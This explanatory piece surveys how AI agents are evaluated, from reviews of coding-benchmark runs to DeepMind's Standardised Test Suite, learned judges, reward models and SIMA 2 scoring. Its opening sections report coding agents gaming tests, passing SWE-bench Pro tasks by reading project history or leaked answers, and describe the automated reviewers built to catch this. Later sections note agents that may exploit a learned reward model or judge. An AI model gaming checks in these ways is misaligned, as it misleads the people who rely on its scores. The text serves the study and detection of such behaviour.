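Even a careful author will miss some flaws, so Luo and colleagues at the data company Scale AI examined the records of 3,810 runs that had already passed, from 29 combinations of model and benchmark. A program first flagged warning signs, such as commands that read a project's version history. A language model then read the record and gave a verdict, which a second model tried to overturn. If the two disagreed, a different model decided.

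The reviewers distinguish unearned passes that involve a violation from those that don't. A violation requires evidence that the agent used a particular bypass, chose it knowingly and gained from it. Other unearned passes may result from a weak checker. The integrity gap is the share of all passes that are unearned, with or without a violation.

Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 each had one attempt at 70 SWE-bench Pro tasks. Fable 5 passed 52 (74 per cent) and Fable 5.1 passed 36 (51 per cent). The review found violations in 39 of Fable 5's passes and 4 of Fable 5.1's. If violations count as failures, the success rates fall to 19 and 46 per cent, which puts Fable 5.1 ahead.

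Neither comparison shows which model is the better programmer. Fable 5 might have solved some of the 39 tasks honestly if it hadn't had access to the answers. The researchers also didn't standardise the test conditions across models. A newer model may have had fewer opportunities to cheat, so they don't attribute the decline to better behaviour.

OpenAI's models show a similar pattern. The review found violations in 71 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 104 passed tasks on SWE-bench Pro (68 per cent) and in none of GPT-6 Astra's 96. The rate also depends heavily on the benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol had violations in 11 of 82 passed tasks (13 per cent).

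Looking only for deliberate cheating would miss many unearned passes. Across all the models and benchmarks, the review found 196 passed tasks with violations and another 117 with unearned passes but no proven violation. With GPT-5.1 Codex on SWE-bench Pro, 29 of the 31 tasks with unearned passes had no proven violation.

### Honest runs that look like cheating

A review can also take credit away from an agent that did nothing wrong. Shao and colleagues compared their automated reviewer, HackDetect, with human labels on 53 Frontier Science runs. It caught 29 of the 38 runs in which the agent copied from the source, and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 in which the agent worked out the answer itself. The test excluded the other three runs, in which the agent relied on memory.

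If a benchmark counts flagged runs as failures, wrongly flagged successes are false rejects. An honest agent that succeeds in 60 per cent of its runs would score 50 per cent if the reviewer flagged a sixth of its successes. With only 12 honest runs in the comparison, the true rate of wrong flags could be from about 5 to 45 per cent.

Wrong flags matter most when cheating is rare. Let *h* be the share of passes that are unearned, *q* the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of honest passes that it flags. The share of flags that are correct is

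qh / (qh + f(1 − h)).

In the hand-labelled sample, where most of the runs involved copying, 94 per cent of the flags were correct. If only 5 per cent of passes were unearned, with the same *q* of 0.76 and *f* of 0.17, just 19 per cent of the flags would be correct. HackDetect may be more accurate on other benchmarks, since it matched all 21 human labels on a sample from MLS-Bench. That sample included runs in which the agent had read a hidden file but not used it.

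Finding a shortcut in a task doesn't prove that an agent used it. The summary by Shao and colleagues reports evidence of "exposures and reward hacking" in 66.7 per cent of AutoLab tasks, but their appendix explains that these are the 24 of 36 tasks in which a shortcut existed. In one of them, the agent could have returned expected values stored in its environment, but it ignored them and wrote a working program.

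Luo and colleagues try to protect honest agents by treating every pass as legitimate unless a reviewer finds evidence against it. To check their system, two of the researchers labelled 39 runs. They agreed on whether a pass was legitimate in 34 cases, or 87 per cent, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.25. Most runs had the same label, so the two would have agreed in about 83 per cent of cases by chance. They gave the same detailed verdict, which included whether there was a violation, in 31 cases, and the automated system matched all of these. But those cases were clear enough for two people to agree on, so the match is weak evidence of how the system handles the other eight, where a wrong flag is more likely.

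Some disagreements are about the task itself. In one run that Luo and colleagues counted as unearned, the agent wrote all seven tests the user had asked for, and they all worked, but it put them in a new file when the scoring rubric required an existing one. The agent got the location wrong but didn't bypass the work, and counting the run as a complete failure would hide that it could write the tests.

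## Replacing the script with human or learned judgement

When people review only the runs that passed, the first selection still depends on a script. In DeepMind's Standardised Test Suite (STS), people choose the situations, the agent attempts them without anyone having to wait, and people judge the results without a script. DeepMind also trained neural networks to predict human judgements, and it now evaluates its video-game agents with a mixture of programs, people and models.

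### The STS step by step

In *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, the researchers first chose ten scenarios for each of 16 categories from a month of recordings in which one person gave another instructions. They had kept these recordings out of training. Some categories matched a prompt that setters had received, so the researchers could filter the recordings by prompt. For the others they had to search harder. Each category includes easy and difficult scenarios so that the suite can distinguish among weak agents and among strong ones.

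A scenario has a context period, a takeover point and a fixed length of time after the takeover. During the context period, the software replays the recording. It gives the agent the images and words that the human solver received and makes the agent repeat the human's actions, so that both have the same history. At the takeover point, for example when the instruction arrives, the agent starts to act for itself. The software records everything until the time is up.

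In one scenario the instruction is "touch the candle which is right of yellow candle with pillow". A successful agent picked up the pillow and touched the correct candle with it. Another agent picked up the yellow candle and touched a nearby cushion with it. This agent failed, but the video shows that it understood "touch" and "yellow candle" and could carry an object across a room.

Agents choose their actions partly at random, so the same scenario can turn out differently each time. The software therefore records ten continuations per scenario, or 1,600 for each agent. Human annotators watch the videos, skipping through them as they like, and place one marker at the first success or failure, whichever comes first. The researchers score and rank agents by their share of successful continuations.

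If the 1,600 continuations were independent, a score of 50 per cent would have a standard error of 1.25 percentage points. But an agent that passes a scenario once will often pass it again. In the extreme case, where each agent always passes or always fails a scenario, the ten repetitions add no information, and the standard error is about 4 points (the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 160). Extra continuations make the score on these 160 scenarios more precise, but predicting how the agent will do in other situations takes more scenarios.

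The markers also show how long each success took, and the success rates on a single scenario show how hard that scenario is. A probe could record both, but only for tasks somebody has coded.

### What the ratings cost and how good they are

Evaluating an agent on the STS takes less than a sixth of the human time that interactive evaluation takes. Interactive evaluation needs about 183 hours of play per agent, so the STS should need at most about 30 hours, or a little over a minute per continuation. Annotators save time because they don't have to think up an instruction, type it and wait for the agent to finish. The group evaluated 5.5 times as many agents a month with 25 per cent fewer annotators, or about seven times as many per annotator.

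This still takes much more human time than a probe. The group put more than 500 agents through the STS, and at 30 hours each that comes to more than 15,000 hours of rating.

The annotators' balanced accuracy of almost 90 per cent is good enough for most comparisons. If the annotators err equally often on successes and failures, a true gap of 10 points between two agents shows up as a gap of about 8.

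Annotators' errors also help to explain why the average human player scored only about 73 per cent. Of the 100 supposedly failed human attempts that the group reviewed, it blamed the player for 59 and the annotator for 41:

| Source of the failure | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Player made no attempt | 25 |
| Player was clumsy or inattentive | 19 |
| Player ran out of time | 13 |
| Player couldn't control the avatar | 2 |
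| Annotator marked a success as a failure by mistake | 11 |
| Annotator was too strict | 15 |
| Answer was ambiguous | 15 |

If this sample is typical, annotators caused about 11 of the 27 missing points, and the average player's true success rate was closer to 84 per cent. Players who did nothing account for about 7 more of the missing points. The paper's finding that agents have reached the level of the average annotator is therefore partly a comparison with people who weren't trying.

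Annotators can't have marked one in ten of all successful attempts as failures, because expert players scored close to 100 per cent. Their mistakes probably fall mainly on untidy attempts, such as a row of potted plants with some lying on their sides.

### Which faults disappear and which move

A person can judge a tower, or an answer to "what are you looking at right now", without anyone having defined success beforehand, so the STS doesn't need a distance that defines "near" or a list of acceptable colours. Someone who sees an agent carry a ball past a bed can also see that the agent hasn't put the ball down.

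Annotators still apply a threshold, but each has their own, and the researchers can't see it or change it as they could change 1 metre to 1.5 in a script. They can send the same videos to more annotators, which at least shows where people disagree.

With human or learned judgement, researchers have to find scenarios instead of writing reward functions. They do this once for each version of the suite, but the rating has to be repeated for every agent. The choice of scenarios can also bias the results. If researchers include many requests that people seldom make, the scores may differ from those in live sessions. If most scenarios are either easy or very hard, scores may rise quickly from 40 to 60 per cent and then stall, even though the agents are still improving.

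Unlike a probe, the STS also requires the simulator to return to its exact state at the takeover point. Building and maintaining software to do this took significant engineering work, which grew as the Playhouse became more complicated. Restoring a real kitchen this exactly would probably be impossible.

The setter stands still after the takeover, because its recorded actions would no longer fit what the agent was doing. The STS therefore can't test a handover or a real conversation. The paper considers splitting a conversation into several scenarios, each testing one reply, but notes that the agent might never have reached those situations in a real conversation. Another trained agent could play the setter, but its mistakes would then affect the test.

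Other laboratories can't easily repeat the results. DeepMind did not release the environments, the data or the annotation tools, and its annotators worked on internal systems. The rule for the Lift probe fits in a few sentences, so an outside group could write its own version in another simulator.

The STS is harder to game than the probes because its scenarios cover more skills and people watch the attempts. But picking the top scorer on a fixed suite favours lucky agents. If 500 equally good agents each had a standard error of 1.25 points, the best would score almost 4 points too high by luck alone. Researchers who look at the same failures for months may also fix those failures without improving the agent more generally. The group planned to add scenarios in batches, which could reveal such narrow fixes, and to keep scoring agents on the older versions so that old results remained useful.

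### Models that predict human verdicts

A learned judge is a network trained to give the verdict a person would give. The DeepMind group built its first learned judges in 2020. The main version received the setter's instruction and 32 frames of video from the solver's point of view, and estimated the probability that a person would call the episode a success.

The model learned only from episodes in which people had followed instructions, and annotators had marked 93 per cent of those as successful. The researchers therefore trained it on equal numbers of successes and failures and reported balanced accuracy, under which always predicting success would score only 50 per cent. They also trained it to distinguish instructions that belonged to the video from those taken from other episodes.

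The judge's balanced accuracy was 82 per cent on new human episodes but only 62 per cent on episodes by the best agent. Human annotators averaged 90 per cent on a mixture of human and agent episodes. One difficulty for the judge was that human recordings ended soon after the solver succeeded, while agents' episodes ran for a fixed time, so success could come much earlier in the video than it did in the human recordings.

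Its estimates of whole agents were much better. Across many versions of the agent, the predicted success rates accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in human raters' success rates (R² = 0.923), and the trend line was close to the line where the two rates are equal.

It is odd that the predictions matched the true rates when the judge was so often wrong about single episodes. Errors multiply the gaps between agents by 1 − *r* − *a*, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. At a balanced accuracy of 62 per cent this is about 0.25, so a gap of 10 points should appear as 2.5. The predictions could match the true rates only if the judge's error rates differed between agents. The judge probably recognised general signs of skill, such as steady movement towards an object, which good agents show even in episodes they fail. That would help it rank ordinary agents, but it might give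 too much credit to an agent that moved smoothly and ignored the instruction.

Judging answers to questions was harder than judging instructions, because the network had to combine the video, the question and the reply, and the human recordings contained few wrong answers. An early model ranked the agents almost correctly but overestimated their success. Its balanced accuracy and its correlation with human verdicts were both significantly worse than for instructions.

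### A reward model built from marks of progress

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used much more detailed judgements, with annotators marking progress and errors within each episode. If the instruction was to put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom, they gave positive marks for picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf, and negative marks for picking up something else or wandering into another room. The data contain 5.1 million marks from about 365,000 episodes, or about 14 per episode.

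Researchers often train a reward model by asking people which of two attempts they prefer. That works for two summaries of the same text, but two five-minute sessions in different rooms with different requests are hard to compare. The group instead compared two moments in the same session. A positive mark between them means the annotator preferred the later moment.

The network gives a number called the utility, *U*(*t*), to everything the solver has seen and read up to time *t*. For an earlier time *t*₁ and a later time *t*₂, the loss to be made small is

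−ln σ(U(t₂) − U(t₁)) if all the marks between them are positive,

−ln σ(U(t₁) − U(t₂)) if all of them are negative,

C(U(t₂) − U(t₁))² if there are none.

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1, and *C* sets the weight of the unmarked stretches. Training skips pairs of moments with both kinds of mark between them. The loss encourages utility to rise after progress, fall after a mistake and otherwise stay level. If a positive mark lies between two moments and the network raises its utility by 2, the loss is 0.13. If the network lowers the utility by 2, the loss is 2.13.

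The researchers also trained the network on artificial mistakes. In a third of cases, they swapped the instruction for one from another episode or replaced the solver's words with someone else's.

The reward at each step is the change in utility, *U*(*t* + 1) − *U*(*t*). Over an episode, these changes add up to the final utility minus the initial utility. An agent that keeps picking up a pillow and dropping it therefore gains nothing overall, provided that each drop lowers utility by as much as the pick-up raised it. The group also tried a network that predicted the marks directly, and used its predictions as rewards. Agents trained this way beat agents trained only by imitation, but did significantly worse than those trained on changes in utility.

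To train an agent, the software recreated a recorded room and replayed what the human setter had done while the agent acted freely. The agent was first trained by behavioural cloning and kept imitating people while it learned from the rewards. In live sessions it succeeded in 89 per cent of interactions. The paper puts this at 92 or 93 per cent of the human rate, which implies that people in the same position succeeded about 96 per cent of the time. The agent also finished faster than the version trained only by imitation, and it improved more at moving objects than at speaking.

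People judged that the agents trained on the probes' scripted rewards did badly, so the learned reward was clearly the better choice here. But the agents trained with the learned reward also practised on real human instructions, while the others practised on six templates. A fairer test of the learned reward alone would give both kinds of agent the same instructions, which is impossible for most human requests because nobody has written checkers for them.

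### Why the model is reliable only near its data

The paper calls reward models of this kind "local" because training determines the utility only for the sort of behaviour that appears in the recordings. Many different networks could fit all 5.1 million marks and still assign different utilities to something no recorded solver did.

Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it changes the agent's behaviour. Suppose that in the recordings, a tissue roll held close to the bathtub almost always went in soon afterwards. The network might then give a high utility to the sight of a roll held there. This error would go unnoticed with people who let go of the roll, but an agent seeking reward could learn to stand there holding it. This example is invented, but the 2020 judge shows the same weakness, since its accuracy dropped from 82 per cent on human episodes to 62 per cent on an agent's.

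The group had two protections. Continued imitation kept the agent close to human behaviour, where the marks were informative. The training data also included recordings of agents. In some, a second person took over the controls when the agent failed. These recordings gave the network examples of typical mistakes and how to correct them.

A rising reward can't show whether this protection is enough. The predicted reward rose about as much on held-out episodes as on training episodes, which suggests that the agent hadn't merely adapted to particular rooms and instructions, but the same network produced both figures. The live sessions are better evidence because people judged the results.

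The lasting remedy is to collect new marks as the agent changes. To try this with towers, the researchers used the 55,000 tower episodes recorded with the original agent to train a reward model and a new agent. They then collected 66,000 more episodes with the new agent and repeated the process. The second new agent built towers better than people did on a test suite made for the purpose. This result required 121,000 episodes for a single kind of request.

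Marks of progress can also make an agent short-sighted. Annotators were told to count knocking over other objects as a mistake, so an agent might learn never to do so, even when it can finish only by knocking an obstacle aside. Judgements of longer stretches of behaviour would capture the final benefit, but there would be fewer of them to learn from.

### Scoring agents in video games

*SIMA 2* (2025), by Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes an agent built on a Gemini model that plays 3D games from the screen image, with a keyboard and mouse. Its evaluation combines methods that the Playroom researchers had mostly used separately:

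| Judge | What it uses | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Program with access to the simulator | Object positions, collected items and other events | Playhouse, two other research environments, and Minecraft tasks from the MineDojo benchmark |
| Program that reads the screen | Text in menus and messages, pixel colours, the agent's own actions | Eight commercial games, including No Man's Sky, Valheim and ASKA |
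| People, five per video | Recording of the attempt | Six of the commercial games |
| Gemini model | Recording of the attempt | Self-training in ASKA and in generated worlds |

Probes are still in use. In the paper's example, a program scores the task "Lift the cube" from object positions. Object positions usually aren't available in commercial games, so the team wrote programs that check the screen for a message. People judge tasks for which neither kind of program is easy to write.

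The team also fixed a weakness similar to that of the Position probe, which passes an agent as soon as a ball comes near a bed. In many tasks, the message must now stay on the screen for several seconds. Some tasks also limit how much the agent may do after finishing, which tests whether it can detect that it has finished. These stricter rules lowered the scores of the previous agent, SIMA 1, so scores from the two versions of the test aren't comparable.

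In another respect, the SIMA 2 team took the opposite approach to the Playroom researchers. It used programs that verify success as training rewards, for the kind of task it also scores by program. This arrangement failed in 2022, so the tasks judged by people are an important check. SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 on both program-scored and human-judged tasks, and nearly as often as humans on both. This is good evidence that SIMA 2 didn't just learn to pass programmed checks. It doesn't show how much training on those checks contributed, because SIMA 2 also contains a much more capable language model.

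Measuring how often a program and a person agree requires both to score the same attempts. Similar averages on two sets of tasks don't measure this. The main text of *SIMA 2* doesn't report an agreement rate.

Raters don't always agree, so the team collects five ratings per video. In the Playroom, individual ratings of human solvers matched the majority verdict about 88 per cent of the time. If five raters were each right 90 per cent of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right 99 per cent of the time. On an ambiguous task, they would tend to make the same mistake, so five ratings would help much less.

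Human players' scores also indicate how strict the judges are. In *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024), the paper on SIMA 1, people succeeded in only 60 per cent of a set of tasks and the agent in 34 per cent. The judges didn't know they were watching people. Some players apparently failed because they did something unnecessary first, such as opening the starship's menu when told to recharge a mining tool. According to the paper, 100 per cent may be unattainable because judges disagree about ambiguous tasks. In the newer tests, some time limits were as short as three seconds, so the team reports human scores both with and without the limits.

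The Gemini judge gives each video a score from 0 to 100 for completing the task and avoiding unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The judge doesn't need access to the game's internal state, so it can score attempts in worlds generated by Genie 3, a model that creates interactive scenes from a description or a picture. The team used a small set of recordings to adjust the judge's instructions until its scores fit people's preferences between pairs of attempts.

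Pairwise preferences can't determine where that limit should be. Squaring every score and dividing by 100 would leave each pair in the same order, but a 60 would become a 36, which would turn a success into a failure. Checking the limit requires people's verdicts on single attempts, which the team also collects.

In ASKA, a game left out of SIMA 2's training, the agent at first scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of practice scored by the Gemini judge, it passed all of them, and its average exceeded that of experienced players. But the same judge supplied both the training signal and the final score, so some of the gain could come from habits that the judge overrates. The team's other test in ASKA is less open to this objection because the game itself determined how far the agent got. A person instructed an agent from a longer round of self-training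 on how to progress through the game, and within an hour it had built a shelter, well beyond what the original SIMA 2 managed.

### The four methods compared

The entries for the STS and interactive evaluation describe DeepMind's use of them in the Playhouse.

| | Probe | STS | Learned judge | Interactive evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Code for every task, then almost no human time | Scenarios for every version, then up to about 30 hours of rating per agent | Human judgements for training or calibration, and more as agents change | About 183 hours of play per agent |
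| Speed | Fast enough to follow training | Agents run offline, then wait for ratings | Fast enough to supply rewards during training | Real time, which excludes very slow agents |
| Coverage | A few tasks with clear physical or verbal criteria | Any recorded request that needs no live partner | Behaviour similar to its data; weaker on spoken answers in 2020 | Anything people ask, including dialogue |
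| Interpretability | High, with one skill and a written rule | Good, with scores by category and videos to watch | Limited, because the reasons for a verdict may be unclear | Limited, because people choose different requests for each agent |
| Exposure to gaming | High if developers train on the score or select by it | Moderate, since scenarios are fixed but people watch the attempts | High if the judge also supplies the reward | Low, though people give weaker agents easier requests |
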